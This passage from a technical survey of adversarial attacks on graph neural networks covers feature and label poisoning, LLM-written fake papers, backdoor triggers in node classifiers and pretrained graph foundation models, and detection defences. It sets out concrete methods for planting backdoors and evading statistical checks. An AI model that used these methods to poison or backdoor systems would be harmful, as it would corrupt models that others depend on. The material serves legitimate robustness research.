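In the example above, the slope is −0.5 up to x = 0.2, zero from there to x = 1/3 and 0.6 after that, so its average is 0.3. In practice, the attacker samples the slope at a limited number of points, and each point requires another gradient calculation. According to Xu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues applied this method to graphs in 2019 and used the results to choose which binary values to flip.

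A third method is relaxation. The attacker lets every entry take any value between 0 and 1, improves the values in many small steps, and then converts them back to zeros and ones by rounding or by random draws. The conversion can reverse much of the improvement. For example, raising ten entries from 0 to 0.3 uses a budget of three changes, but rounding returns all ten to zero.

Ngo and colleagues compared feature versions of five attacks on undefended models, under both evasion and poisoning. Nettack had the best average rank, at 1.52. FGA, which picks flips by their gradients, came second at 2.56, so gradients are often useful despite their errors. PGD, a relaxation method, did much worse. PR-BCD, which also uses relaxation, was the strongest of the five against a GCN on Cora and Citeseer but did worse on PubMed and against other models.

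### Nettack's co-occurrence test

A budget limits how many words an attacker adds, but even a single added word can look out of place. Zügner and colleagues considered requiring the attacker to preserve how often each word occurs in the whole graph. They rejected this as too weak, because two words that had never appeared together could then do so without noticeably changing either word's frequency.

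Their test instead uses a network of words, in which two words share a link if at least one paper contains both. Let S be the set of words originally in a node, k the number of words in S, and $d_j$ the number of other words that occur with word j. For a possible new word i, let $S_i$ be the words in S that have occurred with i. The attacker may add i to the node only if

$$p=\frac{\sum_{j\in S_i}1/d_j}{k}>\sigma,\qquad\sigma=\frac{\sum_{j\in S}1/d_j}{2k}.$$

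The quantity p is the chance of reaching word i by picking one of the node's words at random and following one random link from it. The threshold σ is half the highest value p can take for that node.

Suppose a node contains words a and b, which occur with 4 and 10 other words respectively. The highest possible value of p is (1/4 + 1/10)/2 = 0.175, so the threshold is half of that, 0.0875. A new word that has occurred only with a scores (1/4)/2 = 0.125 and passes, while one that has occurred only with b scores (1/10)/2 = 0.05 and fails. Because b occurs with more words, occurring with b is weaker evidence that a new word belongs.

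The test never blocks deletions, because removing a word cannot create a new combination. In the four-paper graph, "neuron" and "prior" never occur together, so the test stops the attacker from adding "prior" to paper 2. But the attacker can still delete "neuron", which raises the margin as much as adding "prior" would, even though it leaves paper 2 with no words.

On Cora-ML, the test made the attacker's choices look more natural. Without it, the words Nettack changed most often included "david" in neural-network papers and "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models, though neither word appeared in any of the original papers in that class. With the test, the main choices for neural-network papers included "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian", which had appeared in 25, 38 and 28 of those papers. The attack still succeeded against the surrogate, so a reader looking for odd words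 would probably miss many effective edits.

### Rules for the features of new nodes

Nettack's test compares a new word with a node's original words, but an injected node has none. Injection studies therefore need other rules:

| Study or type of attack | Rule for a new node's features | Can a 0/1 record hold the result? |
|---|---|---|
| NIPA | average of the real nodes' features, plus random noise | no |
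| AFGSM | no new pairs of words, and as many words as the average node | yes |
| Attacks on continuous features | every value between the lowest and highest in X | only if every value is 0 or 1 |

In AFGSM, the attacker uses the surrogate's weights to list the words that would help the attack. For each new node, the attacker samples words from this list until the node has the average number of words, avoiding any pair of words that never occurs together in the original graph.

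The effect of this ban depends on the vocabulary. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) built 500-word vocabularies from the raw texts and found that about 97% of word pairs occurred together in Cora, 98% in Citeseer and 99.97% in PubMed. They dropped the ban because it ruled out almost nothing. Nettack's test would also reject very little on such data, since nearly every new word would have occurred with most of a node's existing words.

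The usual version of Cora has a vocabulary of 1,433 words, and each paper contains only about 18 of them. Eighteen words form 153 pairs, so the 2,708 papers contain roughly 410,000 pairs, counting repeats. The vocabulary allows about 1.03 million different pairs, so most never occur, and the ban on unseen pairs is much stricter. The rule still checks only pairs. If one real paper contains words a and b, another b and c, and a third a and c, the attacker may put all three words in one new paper, even if no real paper combines them.

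In NIPA, Sun and colleagues generate a new node's features by averaging the real nodes' features and adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. They describe the results as similar to the clean features, but this can't be true of 0/1 data. The average entry in Cora is about 0.013, so the noise's standard deviation is nearly 80 times the average. About half of a new node's entries would be negative, one in six would be greater than 1, and effectively none would be exactly 0 or 1.

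Rounding would not fix this, because about 31% of the entries would round to 1 or more. The fake paper would then contain about 450 of the 1,433 words, compared with 18 in a typical real paper. A defender could reject the unrounded nodes by checking that every entry is 0 or 1, and the rounded ones by counting words. Some of NIPA's measured damage may therefore come from feature values that a real system would reject.

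For continuous features, Lei and colleagues describe the limit that many injection studies have used since a 2020 competition:

$$x_{\min}\le X_{ui}\le x_{\max}\quad\text{for every new node }u\text{ and feature }i,$$

where $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values anywhere in the original matrix. This prevents absurdly large entries but permits combinations that no real node has. For example, a node could have the maximum value for every feature at once. Some language models produce only vectors of length 1. If the entries of 768-number vectors ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, this rule would accept a vector of length 2.77.

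### How much damage do feature edits do alone?

Feature edits on existing nodes generally do less damage than edge changes. Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on Cora-ML with only feature changes, only edge changes, and both. Edge changes moved the surrogate's margin further than feature changes, and the combined attack worked best, needing about three changes to cause a misclassification. Xu and colleagues describe the effect of features-only Nettack as relatively modest, and found that features-only Metattack had almost no effect on their HellaSwag graph. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) reports that the study using integrated gradients also found feature attacks much weaker than edge attacks.

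Part of this difference arises because the budget counts a new edge and a feature edit as one change each. A new edge in Cora brings in about 18 words from the new neighbour and reduces the weight of the old ones, while a feature edit changes a single word. In the four-paper graph, where each paper contains only one or two words, editing one word was about as effective as changing an edge.

The target's number of links matters too. If a target and its neighbours all have d links, the target's own features have a weight of 1/(d + 1) in the surrogate's score. That is a third for a node with two links and about 1% for a node with 100. Consistent with this, Ngo and colleagues found that feature attacks succeeded, on average, against 94.85% of targets with few links but only 11.92% of targets with many. So feature attacks, though weak in general, are still a threat to poorly connected nodes, which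 are common in citation graphs.

Xu and colleagues found much larger effects when the attacker could change every node's features. In one attack, they moved each node's vector $e_i$ towards the average vector $\bar e$:

$$e'_i=(1-\lambda)\,e_i+\lambda\,\bar e.$$

On Cora, accuracy was 91.5% at λ = 0.9 but 31.3% at λ = 0.92. The second figure is close to what a model would get by always guessing the largest class, which contains 29% of the papers in Cora's largest connected component.

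This collapse probably reflects a failure of training more than a loss of information. The shift makes all nodes' features identical only at λ = 1. For any λ below 1, it shrinks all differences between nodes by the same factor, so a defender could completely undo the shift by rescaling each feature to a standard average and spread.

In a second attack, Xu and colleagues made the nodes' vectors similar to one another and different from the originals. A graph attention network's accuracy on Cora fell from 80.1% to 33.0% on the changed data, but Xu and colleagues report about 90% on clean validation data. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from the altered inputs, as in an evasion attack. Both attacks require control over every node, which few attackers would have.

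Features matter much more for injected nodes than for existing ones. AFGSM became much weaker when Wang and colleagues sampled the new nodes' features at random from the original graph and optimised only the links. They explain that Nettack can make only slight changes to an existing node's features, while an attacker who adds a node can choose almost all of its features.

### Can an attacker write the text?

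A row of X that passes all these tests may still be useless to the attacker. To add a node to a citation graph, the attacker has to publish a paper, and the victim decides how to turn its text into numbers. Lei and colleagues tested how much of an attack's effect remains after this conversion. They measured evasion, mainly against a GCN. On Cora, the attacker added 60 fake papers with up to 20 links each.

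The victim in the first experiments used GTR, a language model that converts a text into a vector of length 1. Lei and colleagues compared attacks that insert arbitrary vectors with two that insert actual text. In one, the attacker computes a harmful vector and uses another model to reconstruct a text from it. In the other, the attacker asks GPT-3.5 to write a paper unlike its intended neighbours. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in per cent. The vector column gives the strongest attack, and both text columns use MetaGIA, one of five methods for linking the new nodes.

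| Graph | No attack | Any vector | Text reconstructed from a vector | Text from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.2 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 80.8 |
| Citeseer | 75.9 | 21.5 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| PubMed | 87.9 | 38.3 | 58.6 | 77.5 |

Most of the harmful vectors had no matching text. On Cora, the vectors of the reconstructed texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Lei and colleagues raised this to 0.67 by keeping each new vector similar to those of its neighbours, but the texts were still incoherent. The table shows results for this version. The papers GPT-3.5 wrote were readable but did far less damage, especially on Citeseer.

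Binary features make the writing task easier to define. In a third attack, WTGIA, the attacker chooses which of 500 words each fake paper should contain and asks a language model to write an abstract with those words. With the open model Llama 3, the attacker can also block the vocabulary words that the abstract should not contain. If the model leaves out required words, the attacker asks for corrections and keeps the version that includes the most of them.

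When the victim also used word lists, WTGIA with randomly placed links reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to 48.3%. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 78.2% when the victim used GTR vectors for the same texts. Texts reconstructed from GTR vectors transferred even less well, leaving a GCN with word-list features 84.9% accurate. The attack is therefore much weaker when the attacker doesn't know how the victim processes text.

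The attacker also has to decide how many words to specify. Lei and colleagues analyse a target with k words and a fake paper with m, under a defence that ignores links between nodes whose cosine similarity is below c. If the fake paper shares a words with the target, their similarity is $a/\sqrt{km}$, so the attacker needs a to be at least $c\sqrt{km}$. The number b of words left for the attack is then at most

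$$b\le m-c\sqrt{mk}.$$

With k = m = 30, about the average in their version of Cora, and their defence's threshold of c = 0.1, three shared words are enough to pass the similarity filter. The other 27 can be harmful, so a filter this lenient hardly restricts the attacker.

The difficulty of writing coherent text imposes a stricter limit. As the attacker specified more words, the language models included a smaller share of them. The attack on Cora and Citeseer worked best with about 50 of the 500 words. On PubMed, when the text also had to stay on topic, GPT-3.5 failed to produce meaningful text when the attacker specified 75 or more words. Experiments that edit only the feature matrix ignore this limit, so they overstate how dangerous larger edits would be in practice.

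A defender can also ignore the links and use only the target paper's own text, which fake neighbours cannot affect. A language model that did this was 89.8% accurate on PubMed but only 67.9% accurate on Cora, where the links provide more useful information.

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) studies poisoning instead. The attacker adds nodes before training and can query a model for predictions, but can't see its weights. For each new node, the attacker chooses a class and samples features from existing nodes of that class, using the model's predictions where labels are missing. The attacker then uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for combinations of class and links that change nearby predictions and make the new node central in the graph.

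Copying an existing node's feature vector avoids impossible vectors, but the copied vector corresponds to that node's text, so the fake paper would have to duplicate the real one or closely imitate it. A plagiarism check could catch many such papers.

The next table compares GraphTextack with attacks on existing nodes. The victim is One-for-All, a graph model whose features come from a language model, and the figures are its accuracy in per cent after poisoning. The text column shows the most damaging of three methods that make small edits to every existing text. The edge column shows PR-BCD with a budget of 5% of the edges. GraphTextack adds 5% new nodes.

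| Graph | No attack | Edited texts | Changed edges | GraphTextack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 62.0 |
| PubMed | 76.2 | 71.8 | 65.0 | 42.1 |
| WikiCS | 76.3 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 61.4 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 75.4 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 66.6 |
| Ogbn-products | 83.5 | 75.5 | 77.9 | 69.1 |

The PubMed results are harder to compare, because accuracy without an attack was 71.7% in the GraphTextack experiments and 76.2% in the others. On Cora and Ogbn-arxiv, editing every text did about as much damage as changing 5% of the edges. It did more damage than that on Ogbn-products and less on the other two graphs. An attacker could rarely edit every text, so these results support the view that small text edits are a weak attack on their own.

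GraphTextack did the most damage on all five graphs, but its choice of features may not be the main reason. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra also adapted Nettack to add copies of existing nodes and optimise only their links. This reduced accuracy on Cora to 62.6%, compared with 62.0% for GraphTextack. They did not test GraphTextack without its class-based choice of features.

Their comparison also provides better evidence that newly written text can poison a model. They adapted WTGIA to poisoning and had Llama 2 write the fake texts. Adding 5% new nodes reduced One-for-All's accuracy from 81.0% to 65.8% on Cora and from 76.3% to 61.0% on WikiCS, where the attack slightly outperformed GraphTextack. The attack kept much of its strength even though the attacker chose words from a word list and the victim used a language model. Some of the damage must come from the added links, and the experiment doesn't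 show how much came from the wording.

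## Changing labels and planting backdoor triggers

An attacker who cannot change links or features may still be able to change some of the victim's training labels. A backdoor attack requires the attacker to act twice, once before training and again when the model is in use.

### Who can change a label

*Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) identifies several possible sources of false labels. Companies often pay crowd workers to label data or collect labels from the web without checking them. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model, and any of them may submit false labels. Where a platform treats user reports as labels, anyone who files enough false reports can also corrupt the labels. An attacker who injects accounts may also choose their labels, as in NIPA.

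Other labels are much harder for an attacker to access. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2027), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of Twitter's fake-account labels, which the company's staff assign and store in a protected internal system.

Wrong labels are also hard to spot in a graph. A reviewer can see that a photo labelled "cat" shows a dog, but cannot check the label of an account or a paper so easily.

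### How much damage a few wrong labels do

Lingam and colleagues tried every single-label change on a tiny version of Cora-ML. The most damaging change lowered a GCN's test accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%. One label matters so much because the model has so few labels to learn from. In the four-paper example, relabelling paper 4 as "neural networks" would leave the model with no example of probabilistic methods.

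On larger graphs, the attacker needs a surrogate. Lingam and colleagues used a linear model like Nettack's but trained it by regression, which has an exact solution. The surrogate's scores for the test nodes are then

$$\hat Y=QH,$$

where H holds the training labels, with one row per labelled node and a 1 in the column of its class. The number $Q_{il}$ measures how strongly the label of training node l affects test node i, and it depends only on the links and features. Changing node l's label from class p to class q changes the total score of the correct classes by

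$$c_l=\sum_{i:\,y_i=q}Q_{il}-\sum_{i:\,y_i=p}Q_{il}.$$

If the attacker has already decided which wrong class each node would receive, the best attack on the surrogate changes the labels with the most negative values of $c_l$. The effects of these label changes add up, so the attacker avoids the problem of edge attacks, where two changes may work only in combination. The formula requires the true classes of the test nodes, which Lingam and colleagues assume the attacker knows, as a worst case.

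The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on Cora-ML after the surrogate attack. In the last column, the attacker may only swap labels between two chosen classes.

| Labels changed | Share of labels | Any classes | Two classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| 14 | 10% | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| 21 | 15% | 59.1 | 65.5 |
| 28 | 20% | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| 42 | 30% | 47.8 | 45.8 |

These results are for a victim that uses default training settings. When the victim tuned its settings, the two-class attack was stronger, even though the unrestricted attacker can make all the same changes and more. The unrestricted attack seems to exploit quirks of the surrogate. With 30% of labels changed, it did 9.9 points less damage to a model trained with the usual classification loss than to one trained by regression like the surrogate, while the two-class attack did slightly more damage to the classification-loss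 model than to the regression one.

Lingam and colleagues also found that earlier studies had exaggerated the damage from label attacks. In a typical test, the defender had 140 possibly poisoned training labels and 500 clean labels for checking the model, but a real defender would train on the clean ones. Correcting this and other errors reduced the damage from one earlier attack, LafAK, by about nine points on Cora-ML. Another attack, which its developers had presented as the strongest available, did no better than random changes at budgets of 5% and 15% once the victim tuned its settings. However, one correction, allowing the labels used for checking to be false too, made every attack stronger.

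The surrogate attack did more damage on average than attacks that differentiate through the victim's training, as Metattack does to choose edge changes. Lingam and colleagues attribute this partly to solving the surrogate problem exactly, since the more complex attacks often fail to find the best changes.

Random label changes can be harmful too. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (March 2026) tested them on 1% to 50% of nodes, and the attack's success grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes.

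Defences against label poisoning are still scarce. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, from October 2026, observes that most existing methods target random, accidental errors, while an attacker picks the most damaging ones. Its defence, CoLAT, scores each labelled node by how much its label conflicts with its neighbourhood. During training, CoLAT repeatedly gives the highest-scoring nodes the labels that are least plausible under the model, so that the model learns to withstand such errors. The method outperformed earlier defences on several graphs.

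The conflict score may be less reliable when labels are scarce. With 140 labelled nodes in Cora-ML, a labelled node has about 0.3 labelled neighbours on average, so it often has no neighbouring label to be compared with.

### How a backdoor works

A backdoored model classifies ordinary nodes correctly but gives the attacker's chosen class, the target class, to any node that carries a trigger. The trigger is usually a small group of linked nodes that the attacker attaches to an existing one. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, divide the attack into three stages, each of which requires something different:

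| Stage | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | attaches triggers to some training nodes and, in the original version, relabels those nodes with the target class | the ability to add nodes and link them to labelled ones; control over labels for the original version; usually some data for a surrogate |
| Training | usually nothing | a victim that trains on the changed graph without removing the triggers |
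| In use | attaches a trigger to the node to be misclassified | the ability to add nodes and link them to that node; a suitable trigger |

Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on nodes without a trigger. A drop in clean accuracy could alert the victim.

Unlike Nettack's attacker, a backdoor attacker can poison the graph before choosing a target node. A fraudster could plant a backdoor now and decide next year which account to protect. But the attack fails if the fraudster can no longer link new nodes to that account.

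A high success rate doesn't prove that the poisoning was necessary. Injection attacks at test time show that attaching three nodes to a node with few links can change even a clean model's prediction for it. To isolate the backdoor's effect, researchers need to test the same triggers on a model trained without them.

### When the attacker cannot relabel nodes

In the original attacks, the attacker attaches triggers to nodes of various classes and relabels all of these nodes as the target class. The nodes' own features and neighbours don't explain the new label, so the model learns to rely on the trigger. Sun and Dai (2025) point out in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* that this mismatch also makes the poisoned examples easier to detect.

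In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change labels and attaches triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the target class. The model can then learn the class from those nodes' ordinary features and neighbours instead of from the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues adapted three existing attacks to this setting. The table shows the attacks' success rates on PubMed, in per cent. For comparison, the first column of results comes from *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), in which Yang, Tang and colleagues relabelled 40 poisoned nodes.

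| Attack | Relabelled, 40 nodes | Clean-label, 100 nodes | Clean-label, 300 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 94.5 | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| UGBA | 91.8 | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| DPGBA | 95.2 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

Tripling the number of poisoned nodes barely helped the attacker. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used an explanation tool to identify the three nodes that mattered most to each prediction on Cora. Trigger nodes made up 42% of these under UGBA but only 12% under ERBA, a clean-label attack that uses random graphs as triggers. UGBA also had the higher success rate against a GCN, at 68% compared with 18% for ERBA.

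They also proved, under simplifying assumptions such as independent node features, that

$$P(\text{target class})\le\exp\!\big(-C\,k\,(\tfrac12-\gamma)^2\big).$$

Here k is the number of important neighbours, γ is the share of them that are trigger nodes, and C is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart. The bound applies when γ is below one half. It is severe when γ is small and weakens to almost no limit as γ approaches one half.

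### BA-Logic: making the model depend on the trigger

Zhang and colleagues designed BA-Logic, which they released in March 2026, to raise the trigger's importance directly. The attacker can attach triggers of three nodes to labelled nodes of the target class, but cannot change labels or any existing node or edge. The attacker sees part of the training data and does not know the victim's architecture or settings. The attack has three main steps:

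1. **Choose the training nodes.** The attacker trains a GCN on the clean graph and picks target-class nodes that it classifies with the least confidence. These nodes have few typical features of the class, so the model has more reason to learn from the trigger.
2. **Train a trigger generator.** This small neural network takes a node's features and produces a trigger for that node. The attacker alternates between training the generator and training a surrogate on the poisoned graph.
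3. **Attach the triggers.** The attacker adds them to the chosen nodes before the victim trains, and uses the same generator on target nodes later.

The generator's loss includes the term

$$\max\Big(0,\;T-\Big(\sum_{g\in\text{trigger}}S_g-\sum_{c\in\text{clean}}S_c\Big)\Big),$$

where $S_j$ measures how sensitive the target class's score is to node j's features. The term is zero once the trigger's total importance exceeds that of the clean nodes by the margin T. Another term keeps the trigger's features similar to those of the node it attaches to.

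The next table shows results for a GCN victim as percentages. The third column gives the highest success rate among six other attacks under the same clean-label rule.

| Graph | Accuracy without attack | Best other attack | BA-Logic success | Clean accuracy after BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.8 | 68.3 | 98.5 | 83.6 |
| PubMed | 86.4 | 71.2 | 96.8 | 86.0 |
| Flickr | 46.2 | 69.7 | 99.98 | 46.1 |
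| Arxiv | 66.6 | 69.7 | 98.0 | 65.8 |

The attacker's budget was large for Cora, the smallest graph. The researchers set aside half of Cora for testing, which left a training graph of about 1,350 nodes. The attacker poisoned 100 of these, adding 300 trigger nodes. With the usual 20 labels per class, the attacker could poison at most 20 nodes. BA-Logic still succeeded 87.1% of the time on Cora with 20 poisoned nodes, and 65.2% with ten. On the much larger Arxiv graph, the triggers for 200 poisoned nodes added less than 1% to the training graph.

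BA-Logic also defeated RIGBD, a defence that removes random edges and looks for training nodes whose predictions change. Clean-label nodes already belong to the target class, so their predictions tend to stay the same without the trigger. The attack's success rate on Arxiv was 93.2% against RIGBD and at least 80.1% against four other defences that Zhang and colleagues designed to counter BA-Logic.

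Clean-label attacks can also work when the model classifies whole graphs, such as molecules. Sun and Dai's attacker chooses a type of node that already occurs in the data, such as a particular atom, and replaces a few random nodes with it in training graphs of the target class. The success rate was about 99% with less than 3% of the training graphs poisoned. But replacing an atom produces a different molecule, so the label, which the attacker leaves unchanged, may no longer be correct.

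### Detecting triggers by their influence

In May 2026, Yang, Tang and colleagues released PRAETORIAN, a defence based on what a trigger has to do. To change a node's prediction, the attacker can use many trigger nodes that act together or a few that each have a large effect. The defender looks for signs of both:

- **Internal correlation.** The defender hides a node's features and trains a model to reconstruct them from its surroundings. Trigger nodes often follow a common pattern, which makes them unusually easy to reconstruct.
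- **External influence.** The defender hides a node's features and measures how much its neighbours' predicted probabilities change.

Yang and colleagues combine the two scores to identify the trigger nodes and the training nodes attached to them. They then retrain the classifier without these nodes, adding a loss term that penalises it for assigning them the target class.

PRAETORIAN reduced the average success rate from 85.0% to 0.55% across four graphs and four attacks with relabelling. GNNGuard, the best of the other defences, left a success rate of 35.1%. Average clean accuracy with PRAETORIAN was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for a model trained on the original graph. When there was no attack, PRAETORIAN wrongly flagged an average of 2.2 of PubMed's 19,717 nodes.

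The defender needs both scores. When the defender used only external influence, DPGBA succeeded 88.1% of the time on PubMed, and when the defender used only internal correlation, GTA succeeded 96.0% of the time on Arxiv. Using both scores lowered these rates to 2.2% and zero, respectively.

The defender identified 91% of trigger nodes on average, but deleting the detected nodes and retraining in the normal way still left an attack success rate of 66.1%. The missed triggers may have been enough to preserve the backdoor, or some triggers may work on clean models too. The penalty in the loss would help in either case, because it trains the model to resist the trigger.

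Yang and colleagues then tested attackers who try to evade the defence. One uses a single trigger node and poisons only nodes that already belong to the target class, which weakens both signals. This attacker's success rate after the defence was at most 18.1%. Another adds noise to the trigger's features and poisons more nodes. This attacker could still succeed at least 80% of the time on Cora, but had to insert many noisy nodes.

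These experiments also suggest that earlier clean-label attacks may be stronger than they seemed. A clean-label version of UGBA, with one-node triggers on only ten training nodes, succeeded 92.2% of the time before the defence was applied. With ten poisoned nodes, Zhang and colleagues' version succeeded only 15.3% of the time on Cora and 11.9% on PubMed. The two teams adapted and tuned the attack differently, so some of BA-Logic's advantage may come from being compared with weak versions of its competitors.

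The main experiments on PRAETORIAN do not include BA-Logic, and it is hard to predict how well the defense would work against it. BA-Logic makes its trigger nodes highly influential and similar to one another, which should make them easier to detect. But hiding a trigger may barely change the prediction for a training node that already belongs to the target class.

### Attackers who publish a pre-trained model

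PRAETORIAN requires the defender to have the poisoned training graph, but someone who downloads a trained model usually doesn't have it. Yang, Li and Li classify attacks through downloaded models, and attacks by companies that train models for others, as white-box because the attacker controls the data, the loss and the weights.

*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who publishes a graph foundation model, a model pre-trained on graphs from several fields for others to adapt to their own tasks. The attacker controls the pre-training but knows nothing about the later users' graphs or classes, so they cannot link a trigger to a particular class in advance.

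Their attack, GFM-BA, instead uses embeddings, the vectors that the model computes to represent nodes:

1. The attacker selects embeddings from the pre-training graphs that are far apart, so that they are likely to fall into different classes in a later task.
2. The attacker trains a generator to produce three-node triggers that move any node's embedding towards a selected one. While doing so, the attacker randomly changes the weights that users are most likely to alter, so that the triggers will survive further training.
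3. Once someone has put the model to use, the attacker tries triggers for different embeddings until one produces the desired class. For example, the attacker could publish dummy papers that cite a target paper and watch its position in a public ranking.

Across three foundation models and five graphs, GFM-BA made the model assign triggered nodes to the attacker's chosen class between 78.5% and 100% of the time. An earlier attack, CrossBA, often sent every triggered node to the same class, but the attacker could not choose which, so nodes ended up in the chosen class only about 14% of the time on Cora, which has seven classes. In a test where any fixed class counted as success, further training by the user lowered GFM-BA's success rate by at most four percentage points. This training used only five labelled nodes per class, so more extensive training might weaken the attack further.

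Luo and colleagues never alter the model's weights. GFM-BA's generator exploits weaknesses that the clean model already has, so the attack is closer to evasion than to poisoning. Anyone who downloads an honestly trained model and has suitable graphs could probably train a similar generator, so users can't rule out this attack by trusting the publisher. The results also don't show how much more a publisher could do by tampering with the training.

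## How small or inconspicuous the changes must be

A budget limits how many changes an attacker may make. Some threat models also require the changed graph to resemble the original closely enough to avoid suspicion.

### What a budget allows

The table applies four common budgets to Cora-ML, with its 7,981 edges and about six neighbours per node.

| Budget | Changes allowed | Share of all edges |
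|---|---|---|
| Fixed number per target | 1 to 5 | at most 0.06% |
| The target's number of links, d | 6 for an average node | 0.08% |
| d + 2 | 8 for an average node | 0.10% |
| 5% of all edges | 399 | 5% |

Nettack's budget of d + 2 can drastically change one node, even though it allows only about a fiftieth as many changes as the 5% budget. An average node has six links, so the attacker gets eight changes, enough to delete all six and replace them with two links to neighbours of the attacker's choice. If the attacker spread the 5% budget's 399 changes evenly over the graph, only about one node in four would gain or lose a link.

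The attacker doesn't have to spread the changes evenly across nodes. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that a percentage budget commonly permits much larger changes to individual nodes than a limit of d + 2 does. Some threat models therefore combine a total budget with a limit per node.

A percentage budget also grows with the graph. Five per cent is 2,216 changes in PubMed and about 58,000 in the citation graph of 169,343 nodes that Ngo and colleagues tested. They consider changing a single edge the realistic case for a targeted attack.

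Per-target budgets usually apply to one target at a time. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, each attack starts from the clean graph. An attacker who made d + 2 changes for every node of Cora-ML, where d is the node's degree, would make about 21,600 changes, 2.7 times the number of edges in the graph. A high success rate over 50 separate targets therefore doesn't show that an attacker could mislead the model about all 50 in one graph without anyone noticing.

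### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* argues that a small budget is not enough to keep an attack hidden. Zügner and colleagues had already added two further rules to Nettack, the co-occurrence test for words and a test of the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with d links is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. The test has four steps:

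1. Take the n nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links and estimate the exponent:
$$\alpha\approx1+\frac{n}{\sum_i\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-1/2}}.$$
2. Do the same for the changed graph, and again for the link counts of both graphs pooled together.
3. Compute the log-likelihood l of each fit, which measures how well the fitted law explains the counts, and compare them:
$$\Lambda=2\,\big[l(G)+l(G')-l(\text{pooled})\big].$$
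4. Allow the change only if Λ is below about 0.004.

Λ is zero when two separate power laws explain the data no better than a shared one. Statisticians would normally conclude that the distributions differ only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose a far lower threshold because they expected a person looking for manipulation to become suspicious early. With this threshold, even two independent samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. The changed graph is not an independent sample, however, because it shares almost all its edges with the original. Λ therefore starts at zero, and an attacker can make some changes before it reaches the threshold.

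The test detects changes in the balance between poorly and well connected nodes. If the fit includes 2,000 nodes, the test allows α − 1 to change by only about 0.2%. When Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack without the test, the degree distribution moved further and further from the original.

But Λ depends on the link counts only through n and the sum of their logarithms. A pair of nodes with 4 and 4 links adds the same amount to that sum as a pair with 2 and 8, because 4 × 4 = 2 × 8. An attacker can therefore offset a change that raises α with another that lowers it.

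The test also ignores which nodes the edges connect. Gosch and colleagues describe a swap that exploits this. The attacker replaces an edge between i and j and another between u and v with edges between i and v and between u and j. Every node keeps the same number of edges, so Λ stays at zero. If i and j belong to one class and u and v to another, both new edges connect different classes. By repeating the swap, an attacker can turn a graph with strong homophily into one where most edges connect different classes.

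In the four-paper example, one swap is enough to change the surrogate's prediction for paper 2. Suppose the attacker replaces the links 1–2 and 3–4 with 1–3 and 2–4. Papers 1 and 4 still have one link each, and papers 2 and 3 still have two. Paper 2's margin rises from −0.37 to 0.04, so the surrogate now predicts probabilistic methods.

Other whole-graph statistics have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* proposes measuring the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links. The swap in the four-paper example leaves assortativity unchanged too. Gosch and colleagues show more generally that an attacker can preserve it by swapping edges whose ends have matching numbers of links.

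Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on Citeseer with and without the degree test and found that the test did not significantly limit the damage to a GCN. They concluded that researchers should always enforce it, since the attack becomes less noticeable and remains effective. The result also means that checking the degree distribution gives a defender little protection. The test is also a poor fit for graphs whose link counts don't follow a power law.

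### Injected nodes and homophily

The degree test covers only links, but the features of injected nodes can also reveal an attack. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, compared injection with rewiring. They found that injection can do more harm, but that a simple filter can remove most of that harm.

Their argument for the greater harm starts from a rewiring attacker who adds an edge between a target u and another node v. An injecting attacker can instead add a new node w, link it to both, and choose its features to have the same effect on u. For a linear GNN with one layer, the required features are

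$$x_w=\sqrt{\frac{3}{d_v+1}}\;x_v,$$

where $d_v$ is v's original number of neighbours plus one. The 3 appears because w has two neighbours. Having matched the rewiring attack, the attacker can adjust $x_w$ further to do more damage. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to more layers and to deleted edges and edited features. They prove that, against a fixed linear GNN, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best rewiring attack, with no larger a budget.

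The proof depends on two generous assumptions. It counts a new node as one change, although the node adds two links and a full row of features. It also assumes that features are continuous. If v has five neighbours, the formula multiplies its features by 0.65, and a 0/1 feature matrix cannot store the resulting values.

The same freedom makes the attack easier to detect. Chen and colleagues measure a node's homophily as the cosine similarity between its own features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

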